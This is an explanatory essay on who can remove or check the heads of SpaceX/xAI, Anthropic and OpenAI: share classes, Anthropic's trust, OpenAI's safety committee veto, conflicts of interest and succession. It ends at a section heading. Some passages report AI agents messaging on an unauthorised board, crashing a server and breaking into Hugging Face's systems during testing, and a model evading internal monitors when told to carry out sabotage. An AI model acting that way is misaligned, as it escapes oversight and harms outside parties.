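Shareholders who cannot remove a chief executive can still try to sue. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and Texas has since made suing much harder. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 29, lets a Texas company set a minimum stake, as high as 3% of its shares, for shareholders who want to bring a *derivative suit*, in which they sue directors or officers on the company's behalf. Before SpaceX's listing, Mint reported a valuation of at least $1.5 trillion, which would make a 3% stake worth at least $45 billion.

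By contrast, a Tesla shareholder with nine shares sued in Delaware over Musk's 2018 pay package and won, although Musk got the package back on appeal. Tesla later moved to Texas too and limited such lawsuits to large shareholders.

SpaceX's bylaws also prevent shareholders from suing as a group. Every shareholder dispute must go to the Texas Business Court, a recently created state court, or to private arbitration if that court cannot hear it. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* describes the arbitration as otherwise close to ordinary litigation, with a full right of appeal on points of law. But an investor who has lost a few thousand dollars will rarely find it worthwhile to sue alone.

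Delaware judges can also block a manoeuvre that is technically legal but unfair, as they did with Alex Bäcker's ambush at QLess. The Texas Lawbook describes Texas law as developing differently. Texas courts have decided far fewer corporate disputes, which makes the result of a challenge harder to predict and usually favours whoever is already in control.

Shareholders also have few ways to apply pressure short of a lawsuit. Sen, Kerber and McGee reported for Reuters that Texas makes it harder to campaign for rival directors or make a takeover bid that the board opposes. To put a proposal to a vote, shareholders need at least $1 million in stock or 3% of the company. According to *Reading SpaceX's S-1*, they must also have held the stock for six months and ask for support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Musk could still defeat a proposal that met these requirements.

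The board is unlikely to resist Musk. Because he controls most of the votes, SpaceX can opt out of stock exchange rules that allow only independent directors on the committee that helps choose new directors. The National Law Review reports that the research firm Morningstar considered the board broadly friendly to Musk and listed dealings between SpaceX and his other companies, including SpaceX's purchase of about $131 million of Tesla Cybertrucks in 2025.

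For the public, the removal clause matters more than the limits on lawsuits. Shareholder suits mainly protect shareholders' money and usually come after the damage is done. But the threat of a suit gives directors a reason to ask questions and keep records, and that reason is much weaker at SpaceX.

### The case for a founder whom nobody can remove

Supporters of founder control argue that some projects take longer than investors are willing to wait. Tesla has one vote per share, and its shareholders have fought Musk over his pay and called for his dismissal. Governance experts cited in The Star's *Musk cements power in SpaceX IPO* (2026) say SpaceX's rules spare it those disputes. Some investors like this, including Joel Shulman, whose fund owns SpaceX shares. He told Sen and colleagues that he would rather have Musk "making these decisions and be in control".

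Musk has also presented control as a safety measure. He wanted a larger share of Tesla's votes before building up its AI business because he feared that activist investors would take over the company. Asked about this at the OpenAI trial, he said he wanted to prevent a future like that in the film *The Terminator*. Shareholders cannot replace a founder who has secure control for refusing to release a profitable but dangerous product.

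SpaceX's super-voting shares already protect Musk from a takeover, because outside investors cannot elect a majority of the board and so could not install directors to dismiss him. The removal clause adds almost nothing to this protection. It protects him only from a board whose majority he elects himself, and so blocks the one group that might act if he, rather than an investor, became the danger.

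SpaceX's structure falls short of a standard that Musk himself described to Tesla's investors in 2025. According to Mint, he said he wanted enough control to keep Tesla on a good course, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) argue in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* that even investors who think Musk is the best possible leader should worry about how he will divide the company's value between himself and them, since the charter lets him take business opportunities that come to SpaceX. He could also sell most of his stake and keep control, and his decisions would then cost him much less than they cost other shareholders. He isn't required to give SpaceX any particular amount of his time, and he spent long periods away from Tesla while he bought Twitter and later led DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting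 effort.

In their most important objection for an AI company, they asked whether investors could be sure that Musk, then 54, would still be a suitable leader at 74 or 84. If he dies or becomes incapacitated, control will presumably pass to his heirs or to the people who manage his trusts, and the prospectus does not name them. An argument for trusting a particular founder with dangerous technology does not apply to unnamed successors.

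Large investors also objected before the listing. One letter called the reported arrangements "novel and extreme", according to Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026). The Council of Institutional Investors, which has long opposed unequal voting rights, warns in The Star's *Explainer-From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) that a "founder-knows-best approach" can keep executives from seeing the need for change.

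The objections did not stop the sale. Public investors bought about $75 billion of shares on June 12, 2026, the largest amount any company has raised in a listing, as Bebchuk and Kastiel noted afterwards. The sale is weak evidence that investors approve of the removal clause. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told The Star that most portfolio managers would find SpaceX "very difficult not to buy", because its size means that a fund without it could fall behind the market. Investors who dislike the arrangement can at least demand a lower price, but people whom xAI's models might harm get no such compensation for the risk.

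## Anthropic's trust, founders' share and employee votes

At SpaceX, Musk can keep his job without anyone else's support. Dario Amodei is in a weaker position at Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the Founder LLC, in which Amodei has one vote out of seven, chooses the other directors. The directors elected by the trust could therefore dismiss him against the founders' wishes, but the founders might then join with employees to take away the trust's power.

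### Who elects the seven directors

Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had completed its stock market listing, selling 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. Class A is one of five classes of stock, and Anthropic describes their voting rights on the cover of its October prospectus. According to thezvi, Google and Amazon hold Class N shares.

| Class | Main holders | What they vote on | Economic stake |
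|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
| F | The Founder LLC | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the other three directors | No |
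| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

The single Class F share keeps its 50.1% no matter how many new Class A shares Anthropic issues. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, Anthropic warned buyers that they could not change the outcome of a director's election "regardless of how they vote".

Google and Amazon cannot vote their Class N shares to protect a chief executive they like, but they have other influence. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to contracts filed with the prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Directors who expected a dismissal to hurt sales would have to consider the risk to that funding. Microsoft also had no vote at OpenAI in 2023, but its job offers helped bring Altman back.

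Shortly before the listing, loops (2026) worked out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* who had elected each director. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board. Preferred shareholders, mostly outside investors, had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Founder LLC's votes now decide those three seats.

The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps held its fourth seat until he resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October.

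Anthropic's prospectus describes the trust's directors as "a majority of the authorized members" of the board, a count that includes empty seats. The promise therefore does not guarantee that the trust will have elected a majority of the directors serving at any given time. With one of its four seats vacant, the trust had elected only three of the six serving directors.

### How the trust could remove Amodei

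The trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It would have to work through the board:

1. The trustees learn of a problem. They do not run the company or set its strategy, so they would probably hear about it from directors, managers or worried staff.
2. They raise it with the directors they elected. They can argue for a dismissal but cannot order one, because directors must decide for themselves.
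3. If a director refuses, the trustees can remove that person and elect someone else. They need to find a willing candidate, who cannot properly promise a vote in advance.
4. The board meets and votes. The notice required for a special meeting would give Amodei time to organise.
5. The board appoints a successor. The company's president is Amodei's sister, so the directors might have to choose another executive or someone from outside.

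The vote could be very close. The table assumes that Anthropic uses Delaware's default rules, every director attends, and the three directors outside the trust's control oppose the dismissal unless listed in favour.

| Directors in office | Who favours dismissal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | All four trust directors | Passes, 4–3 |
| Seven | Three of the four trust directors | Fails, 3–4 |
| Six, with one trust seat empty | All three trust directors | Fails, 3–3 |
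| Six, with one trust seat empty | All three trust directors and Razavi | Passes, 4–2 |

With one seat empty, opponents of a dismissal could also prevent a meeting, because the quorum would still be four. If the Amodeis and Razavi stayed away, the other three could not act. But if all six came and Dario Amodei then left because of his conflict of interest, three votes of the remaining five would be enough to dismiss him.

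The charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break tied votes unless he had a conflict of interest, according to loops. A vote on his own dismissal would presumably count as a conflict, but this would hardly matter because a tied motion fails anyway. The trustees could best prepare by keeping all four of their seats filled.

If the dismissal passed, the founders could not reverse it the way Zuckerberg could at Meta. Their 50.1% does not let them replace the trust's directors. Adding board seats would not help, because the trust's directors are supposed to hold a majority of the authorised seats however many there are.

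Amodei would keep his board seat, however, because the trust does not control it. The shareholders could replace him, but in practice this would require a majority of the founders to agree.

The founders could also start a removal. If the Amodei siblings voted together against it, four of the other five founders would have to agree. They could then fill the three seats they control with people open to a change, and those directors would need the support of only one trust director. The co-founders work with Dario Amodei and might notice a decline in his judgment long before the trustees did. But they are also his longtime friends and colleagues, and most would be voting against someone who outranks them.

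### How the founders share one vote

The members of the Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides, so the Amodeis need two of the other five to control the share. Protos reports that Anthropic left out Benjamin Mann, who has worked there since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder.

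If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A vote, subject to a quorum, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. For example, three founders might want to keep a director and three to replace them, while one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes favour replacement, 60% of the Class F votes also count for replacement, and the director loses the seat. A split among the founders gives public shareholders the decisive vote, which they otherwise lack.

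The founders would have a large say even then. The revised prospectus lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each of them, including some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The total is about 1.7 billion shares, more than Anthropic sold to the public in the listing. Rijo reports that Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under agreements that the charities cannot revoke. He would keep those votes after a dismissal if the agreements name him personally rather than whoever is chief executive.

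It is less clear whether Amodei would keep his vote in the Founder LLC if he were dismissed. CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* reported a month before the filing that the founders' control depended on at least three of them keeping a minimum number of shares. Under that rule, he would still qualify. But Financial Express describes the revised rule as one vote for each "continuing founder". If "continuing" means still working at Anthropic, he would lose his vote if he left the company, but perhaps not if he moved to another job there.

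His vote would decide the outcome only if the other six founders split evenly. In that case he would win four to three with his vote, but without it the founders would have no majority and the Class A shareholders would decide.

The founders keep control as long as at least three of them remain eligible. If the number stays below three for 90 consecutive days, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment 450 days later, according to Libnanews. The share could therefore remain in place for about a year and a half after the number of eligible founders fell to two. The arrangement can also end in other ways, such as the dissolution of the Founder LLC.

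The founders can give away the 80% of their equity that they have pledged to charity and still keep this voting control, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Giving it away may make them less driven by profit, but a bad decision about who runs the company would also cost them less.

Once the Class F share is gone, Class A shareholders will elect the three other directors and the trust will keep its four. The board will also divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL. The trustees would gain influence over the company when the founders left, but they might be slower to use it. Delaware law usually limits the removal of a staggered board's directors mid-term, so unless Anthropic's charter exempts the trust, the trustees might have to wait for an election to replace a director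 who refused to act.

### Who can overrule the trust

For years, outsiders could not tell how secure the trust's power was. The charter in force in early October 2026 gave other shareholders no way to overrule the trust, loops found. Converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. loops concluded that any way to dismantle the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

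Earlier reporting put the threshold for overruling the trust at 85% of shareholders' voting power. If that threshold applied to general votes today, the founders, with 50.1%, would need another 34.9 percentage points out of the 49.9 that Class A shareholders hold, or about 70% of the Class A votes. Ordinary investors could then protect the trust by refusing to vote with the founders.

Anthropic published the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its prospectus in October. If thezvi is right, the founders and employees can now overrule the trust together without the support of outside investors, but neither group can do so alone.

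The employees' votes come from Class E stock, which Anthropic describes as "entitled to vote only on certain limited matters". *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes those matters as specified protections. Employees cannot use Class E to elect directors or to vote on whether Amodei should keep his job. The stock still matters to his position because it gives employees a say over the body that can put his job at risk.

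According to thezvi, Class E stock is allocated almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity, so employees have unequal votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 early employees have each pledged 500,000 shares and 2,000 later ones have each pledged 10,000. The early employees would hold 83% of the votes but make up 9% of those who pledged. The founders would mainly need to persuade the longest-serving employees, and most of the roughly 5,300 staff would have little influence.

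Weighting votes by charitable pledges may favour people who care about more than their own wealth, which would suit a vote on a body meant to protect the public. But early employees are also the most likely to know the founders personally and trust them.

Rijo reports that an employee who goes to work for a competitor loses this stock. Unlike the OpenAI staff who threatened to join Microsoft, Anthropic employees who left for a rival would lose their votes on the trust, so supporters of a dismissed chief executive would have a reason to stay and vote. Critics who left for a rival over safety concerns would also lose their votes, and the remaining voters would on average be friendlier to management.

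If the trust's four directors dismissed Amodei, the founders would have to agree among themselves to overrule the trust before they could bring him back. Libnanews reports that some of their decisions need more than a simple majority. If this is one of them, any three founders could block it under a five-vote threshold, or any two under a six-vote threshold. The employees would then have to approve. If both groups agreed and the trust lost its seats, the founders could presumably use their 50.1% to elect a new majority, which could reinstate Amodei.

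Overruling the trust would probably take longer than the five days it took to restore Altman, even if everyone hurried, because thousands of employees might have to receive a proposal and vote on it. An interim chief executive would run the company in the meantime. But if a majority of the founders announced that they would overrule the trust, and enough early employees said they agreed, the four directors would know they were likely to lose and might settle at once, without waiting for the vote.

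The trustees could also avoid a confrontation altogether. If they expect the founders and staff to side with Amodei, they have little reason to replace a reluctant director, because the trust could permanently lose its power if they tried.

### How independent the trustees are

According to Lichtenberg, the trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic's stock directly. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to Anthropic's description of the trust, as quoted by loops. A chief executive therefore cannot simply decline to renew a trustee who causes trouble, but the short terms make it easy for the other trustees to do so.

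The trust is meant to have five members, according to Financial Express, but news reports from October name four. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* lists Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. All four are accomplished, and their reputations do not depend on Anthropic. None is known mainly for work on AI safety, although Anthropic lists that field first among the expertise it wants in trustees. thezvi calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

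That criticism is fair but does not settle whether the trustees could supervise a chief executive. If Amodei misled the board about a model, they could recognize that without understanding its inner workings, but they would need technical help to judge a good-faith disagreement between him and the company's safety researchers about the danger.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, moved from the trust to an executive job at Anthropic. His move shows a gap in the rule against trustees holding stock, because a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who could offer one. The move does not show that Cuéllar was lenient as a trustee. Anthropic could close the gap by barring trustees from working there for some years after they leave the trust.

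The empty board seat is more worrying than Cuéllar's move. From May until at least early October 2026, the trust left itself without a majority of the serving directors. In that time Anthropic prepared its listing, amended its charter and asked shareholders to approve the founders' new share. The trustees may have been looking for the right person, and nothing suggests that the other three directors wanted to oppose the founders but could not. But if the trustees had expected to need their majority, they would probably have filled the seat sooner.

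The trustees depend largely on the company they supervise for information. According to CNA, they advise its leaders on major decisions about AI risks, which gives them some regular contact. The pre-listing charter also required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust can also hear from the directors it elects, including Liddell and Narasimhan, who make up the board's safety and risk committee. But if managers kept a problem from the board, the trustees would probably not hear of it unless an employee told them.

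Because the trust can elect most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that requires an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on that committee, according to KSL. She therefore helps oversee nominations to the board that supervises her brother, although the trust still chooses its own four directors.

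### Whether the trust is powerless

Critics have suspected for years that the trust has little real power, partly because Anthropic kept the terms for overruling it secret. Now that the terms are public, the critics have a stronger argument, because the people who can overrule the trust are the chief executive's co-founders and the employees who work for him. OpenAI's staff and senior executives had no formal power to undo a dismissal when they did so in 2023, whereas the same kinds of people at Anthropic have a lawful procedure for it.

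Anthropic has reasons for including a failsafe. Only existing trustees elect new ones, so if they became careless, or if someone with other aims gained influence over them, a trust that nobody could overrule would control most of the board indefinitely. Fried and Reiter's account of Ben & Jerry's shows how much damage self-appointed guardians can do when the owners cannot replace them. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it called the arrangement an experiment and said that very large majorities of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. In its 2026 prospectus, KSL reports, Anthropic gives a similar reason for planning for the end of the trust's special stock: "to preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

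UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic told investors its structure has no direct precedent among public companies, so experimenting is reasonable. The choice of who can end the experiment is harder to defend. Under the 85% rule, the founders would have needed investors' support to end it, and investors might have backed them only to protect profits. The new arrangement leaves those investors out, which protects the trust from shareholders who want faster growth. It protects the trust much less from the founders, even though a trust that elects most of the board is the main check on them.

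The trust still has considerable power. Its directors can dismiss Amodei in a single meeting if all four agree. To bring him back, his allies would then have to organise two groups of voters in public, at a listed company that has told investors and customers that the trust helps to keep it responsible. Some employees joined Anthropic because of its concern for safety and might refuse to abolish the company's main independent check, particularly if the directors published good evidence for the dismissal.

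The trust would be strongest in a dispute that divided the founders and weakest if Amodei lost the directors' confidence but kept the loyalty of his co-founders and senior staff, as Altman largely did in 2023. A failsafe against a captured trust does not have to work quickly. If a vote to overrule the trust took effect only after six months, Anthropic could still remove bad trustees, but a dismissed chief executive could not use the vote to return within days.

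## Limits a board can set without dismissing anyone

Dismissing a chief executive is so costly that a board with no milder option may tolerate a great deal before doing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that directors expect a dismissal to cost $100 billion in lost staff and delayed funding. The chief executive wants to release a model with weak safeguards, which they expect to cause $20 billion of harm. If they can only dismiss or do nothing, they will do nothing, and a chief executive who knows this can take any risk that the board expects to cost less than $100 billion. If they can instead delay the release at a cost of $2 billion, they will delay it.

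Using a milder power also leaves a record. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had little to show employees except complaints they were unwilling to publish. If a board has ordered a delay and the chief executive has ignored it, staff can easily understand a dismissal.

Directors may keep using milder powers to put off a dismissal they ought to make. These powers also depend heavily on what managers tell the board. They therefore work better when directors doubt a chief executive's judgment than when they doubt the person's honesty, which was the main concern OpenAI's directors had about Altman.

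### A veto over releasing a model

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the best-documented veto at a leading AI company. It belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board, and its chair is Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman sat on the committee until 2024, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025).

The committee comes in at the end of a process that managers control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's internal safety rules from April 2025, describes the steps:

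1. Staff test the model and report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms.
2. The group judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation.
3. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. He can also decide without waiting for the group.
4. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

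OpenAI can rewrite the framework on its own, but not its October 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). The memorandum lets the committee require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. It also requires OpenAI Group to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. A San Francisco court hears any disputes, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power to halt releases among Delaware's conditions.

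Halting a release probably takes fewer votes than dismissing Altman. The committee had four members in November 2025, and Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. If nobody has left and a simple majority decides, three votes are enough to halt a release, while dismissing Altman takes six at OpenAI Group. Kolter and Christiano would need one more member. Neither has a vote on the company's board, where Christiano is an observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation, so both owe their duties as directors to the charity alone. But the Foundation's full board, which includes Altman, presumably chooses the committee's members. The California memorandum requires advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but not of a change in its membership.

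OpenAI has not published the contract, and its exact wording matters. If every release needs the committee's approval, a model stays unreleased while members are still asking questions, but if the committee can only object, a model is released whenever they are too slow or too poorly informed to stop it.

The committee has used its power. Kolter would not tell O'Brien in 2025 whether it had ever held up a model, but he testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice. He also said that its requests for more information had delayed other releases and that there had been no pushback, according to the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. This is good evidence that managers listen to the committee, but weaker evidence that it could stop a release Altman badly wanted, because the models and the reasons for the delays are not public. Managers may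 have accepted the delays out of respect for the committee's authority, or because the delays mattered little to them.

The committee's part in later decisions is harder to determine. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed work on the model in August 2026 because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than a month later, with stronger protections. The company found that the model respected security boundaries better than its predecessor but could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. Reasonable people could disagree about releasing such a model, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) does not mention the committee's view.

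Later in September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Managers may have acted because they expected the committee to object, or they may have reached the same decision without it.

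The committee cannot itself switch off a model. If Altman released one against its orders, the Foundation would have to go to court or use its power to replace OpenAI Group's directors. A board can use the veto before considering a dismissal, but the veto still relies on the threat of dismissal.

Anthropic's arrangement is less explicit. Its board has a two-director safety and risk committee, according to KSL, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust only advises on major decisions about AI risks. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" to defer to the board.

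Four of Anthropic's seven directors could presumably order a release stopped, but only if they learn of the dispute in time, and Anthropic has no clear public rule requiring contested releases to go to them. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic does warn investors that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. That warning prepares shareholders for a costly delay, but it doesn't establish who would order one.

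There is no publicly known case of Anthropic's committee or board blocking a release. That could mean the committee is working well because managers avoid proposing anything the directors would reject. It could equally mean that nobody has tried to use the power.

### A right to information

Any director of a Delaware company can inspect its records, but this right helps only if the director knows there is something to look for. One of OpenAI's directors, for example, learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Directors would have a stronger right if managers had to report certain things without being asked.

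Kolter is not a director of OpenAI Group, so he has no automatic right to inspect its records. The California memorandum instead lets him attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receive everything regularly shared with that board, along with any other safety information it gets. He has these rights as his committee's chair, and the memorandum does not extend them to the other members. The Foundation announced Christiano's observer role, but the memorandum does not include it, so it may be easier to withdraw.

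Kolter's right covers only what the company's directors receive, so if managers keep a problem from the board, they keep it from him too. The committee can also demand reports from managers, but someone must first suspect that a report is needed.

The problem may not even reach senior managers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The company's AI agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board since May 12. On June 27 OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on July 7. The company realised its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it. Not For Private Gain, which assembled this timeline largely from OpenAI's disclosures, could not establish whether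 the committee heard about any of the earlier problems. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee its investigation.

A board can miss such warnings even when nobody hides them. The staff who saw the activity in June seem to have misjudged how serious it was. A rule that relies on managers to report "serious" incidents would probably have failed for the same reason. A company could instead list the events that staff must report to the committee within a day, such as any sign that a model has got around the limits of its test environment. If OpenAI had reported the June 27 finding, the committee would have had more than a week to ask questions before testing resumed.

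The breach also shows the limits of a veto that applies only to releases, because it happened while OpenAI was still testing the models. The committee's remit covers model development as well as release, so it could have stepped in if it had known.

Directors also need time and help to understand what they receive. After the committee reviewed the o1 model in 2024, OpenAI said members would get regular technical reports and meet the company's safety teams. But the members are part-time and apparently have no staff of their own. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who later co-wrote Not For Private Gain's review, told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

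The Foundation could probably fix this itself. Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group must provide the staff and other resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. But staff on loan from OpenAI would still depend on its managers for their careers, so the committee would do better to hire at least a few people who do not.

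### Control of the chief executive's conflicts of interest

A chief executive has a conflict of interest when a decision that is bad for the company could benefit him or her financially. The board's control usually starts with disclosure. Once the chief executive reports an outside stake, independent directors can forbid a deal, set conditions on it or have someone else handle it.

Altman's finances make this unusually important at OpenAI. He has no direct stake in the company, which paid him $66,000 in 2024, but he has invested in hundreds of start-ups, according to an April 2026 Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. At the trial in May, he acknowledged an indirect stake in OpenAI through the start-up investor Y Combinator, Tech Brew reported. He may therefore gain more from a deal between OpenAI and one of his other companies than from OpenAI's success.

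Helion, a nuclear fusion company, is the clearest example. Altman has owned shares in it since 2014 and put in $375 million in 2021. He later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in a funding round that would value Helion at roughly $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion in January 2025. A stake worth $100 million at the earlier valuation would have been worth almost $650 million at the new one, ignoring dilution from new shares.

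Altman was supposed to take no part in OpenAI's decisions about Helion, but he could evidently still propose a deal. That left employees to judge whether OpenAI should put money into a company their boss had invested in. Some doubted that Helion's technology would work, and some avoided the Slack channel about the deal because they feared their comments might end up in court.

OpenAI refused to invest, so some control worked, although it is not publicly known whether directors or managers decided this. But OpenAI also signed an agreement giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's power by 2035. Helion then cited that agreement in talks with other investors. By April it was seeking money at a valuation of $15 billion, still nearly three times the figure from January 2025. Altman left Helion's board in March, saying it was difficult to be on both boards as the two companies explored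 working together.

Altman also proposed that OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket company in which his family's investment firm owns shares. People close to OpenAI said those talks were no longer active after the Journal asked about them in December 2025, though the companies kept discussing a launch agreement.

After Altman's return in 2023, the new board said it had created an audit committee to review conflicts of interest and had strengthened its policy on them, but it never published the details. The California memorandum also requires an audit and risk committee made up only of independent directors. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation of who sits on it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the policy allowed Altman to pitch Helion to his own company or he bypassed it.

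A stricter policy would send any deal with a company the chief executive partly owns straight to the independent directors, who would hire their own advisers. The chief executive could answer their questions but could not propose terms or discuss the deal with staff. Under this policy, OpenAI's employees would not have had to judge the Helion proposal.

A policy based on ownership would miss conflicts that do not involve money. OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs, a company developing links between brains and computers. Altman helped start it and sits on its board, but a spokesperson said he owns no shares. Merge Labs competes with Musk's Neuralink, and such a policy would not cover a chief executive who wanted a deal partly to beat a personal rival.

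These controls also matter for safety. A chief executive with a large stake in a power company could profit from building data centres faster than the safety staff think wise. Directors who do not know about the stake would have no reason to question the chief executive's advice to build that fast.

### A prepared successor

OpenAI's board went through two interim chief executives in three days in November 2023. A board can avoid this by getting a successor's agreement to serve in advance, having lawyers draft the terms, and arranging for control of the bank accounts and computer systems to change hands as soon as the vote is over. Having a successor ready makes the threat of dismissal more believable, and so makes the board's other powers harder to ignore, although it does not limit the chief executive directly.

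Directors can prepare for a dismissal without revealing any distrust, because every company needs a plan in case its chief executive dies or falls ill. But a close colleague of the chief executive, who would reassure everyone after an illness, might try to reverse a dismissal, as Mira Murati did at OpenAI. A board therefore needs to know whether its candidate would also serve after a dismissal, and it may need a second candidate.

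There is little public information about succession at either company. Some OpenAI shareholders have privately suggested Bret Taylor, the chair of both its boards, to succeed Altman, according to Mint. Taylor responded with a statement praising Altman, and there is no sign that the directors have chosen a successor. They may have a confidential plan or none. Altman has handed over many of his management duties, so other executives have some practice running the company.

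A board that chooses one of its directors as successor can lose a vote it needs. At OpenAI, if Taylor expected to get Altman's job, he would have good reason to recuse himself from the vote to dismiss Altman. If the two-thirds rule counts every non-employee director in office, the motion would then need six of the remaining seven votes. At Anthropic, Reed Hastings would be a plausible interim chief executive because he ran Netflix for more than two decades. But he is one of the trust's four directors, and a dismissal could need all four of their votes.

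An executive from inside the company avoids that problem and is more likely to have the staff's trust. The board can give likely successors more responsibility and regular contact with the directors well before it needs one. A chief executive who feels threatened can block this by keeping deputies away from the board or pushing out the strongest of them. The directors should therefore meet senior managers without the chief executive present and ask why any of them leave.

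## Whether chief executives should promise not to resist removal

A prepared successor can take over smoothly only if the outgoing chief executive allows it. Altman, Amodei and Musk have all spoken publicly about whether anyone could remove them, but there is no public record of any of them promising to accept removal.

### What Altman, Amodei and Musk have said

In June 2023, Altman said that OpenAI's board could fire him. He was describing the board's power, and he made no promise that he would not resist if the board used it.

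Altman does not appear to have made that promise since. In November 2026 the podcaster Raj Shamani asked him what he had done right, given that 700 employees had threatened to resign over his dismissal. Altman said it was not about him in particular and attributed the support to having gathered people who shared a mission, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). If he is right, the staff might revolt again without being asked, and it would help to know what he would tell them. He came closest to a promise during the talks about his return, when he privately texted Mira Murati offering to "just walk away".

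Speaking about the OpenAI crisis, Amodei told TIME in 2024 that Anthropic's checks and balances made it "much harder for something like that to happen". He could have meant a board dismissing its chief executive without warning, or a staff and an investor forcing the board to back down. Investors would mostly want protection from a sudden dismissal, while anyone relying on the Long-Term Benefit Trust needs protection against that kind of pressure on the board.

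Amodei was more specific in a Bloomberg interview in June 2026. TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO* reports that he said the trust could remove a majority of the directors and, through that power, remove him. In Bloomberg Originals' *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, he also said the world would not get through the arrival of AI with "figures who try and be at the center of everything". Someone who believes that has a good reason to accept removal, but Amodei did not say what he would do if he were removed.

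Musk told Tesla's investors in 2025 that it should remain possible to remove him in case he went "crazy". Mint reported that Tesla had considered giving him super-voting shares but found that it could increase his control only by issuing him more stock. Shareholders later approved a pay package that could give him that stock. At SpaceX, only holders of his own class of shares can remove him, so he cannot truthfully say even that others can fire him, which is a weaker statement than a promise not to resist removal.

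His remark does identify the most important case. A chief executive who has "gone crazy" will probably not think so, and will be sure the directors are making a terrible mistake. So a promise to leave quietly is useful only if it applies when the chief executive thinks the board is wrong.

### What the promise would cover

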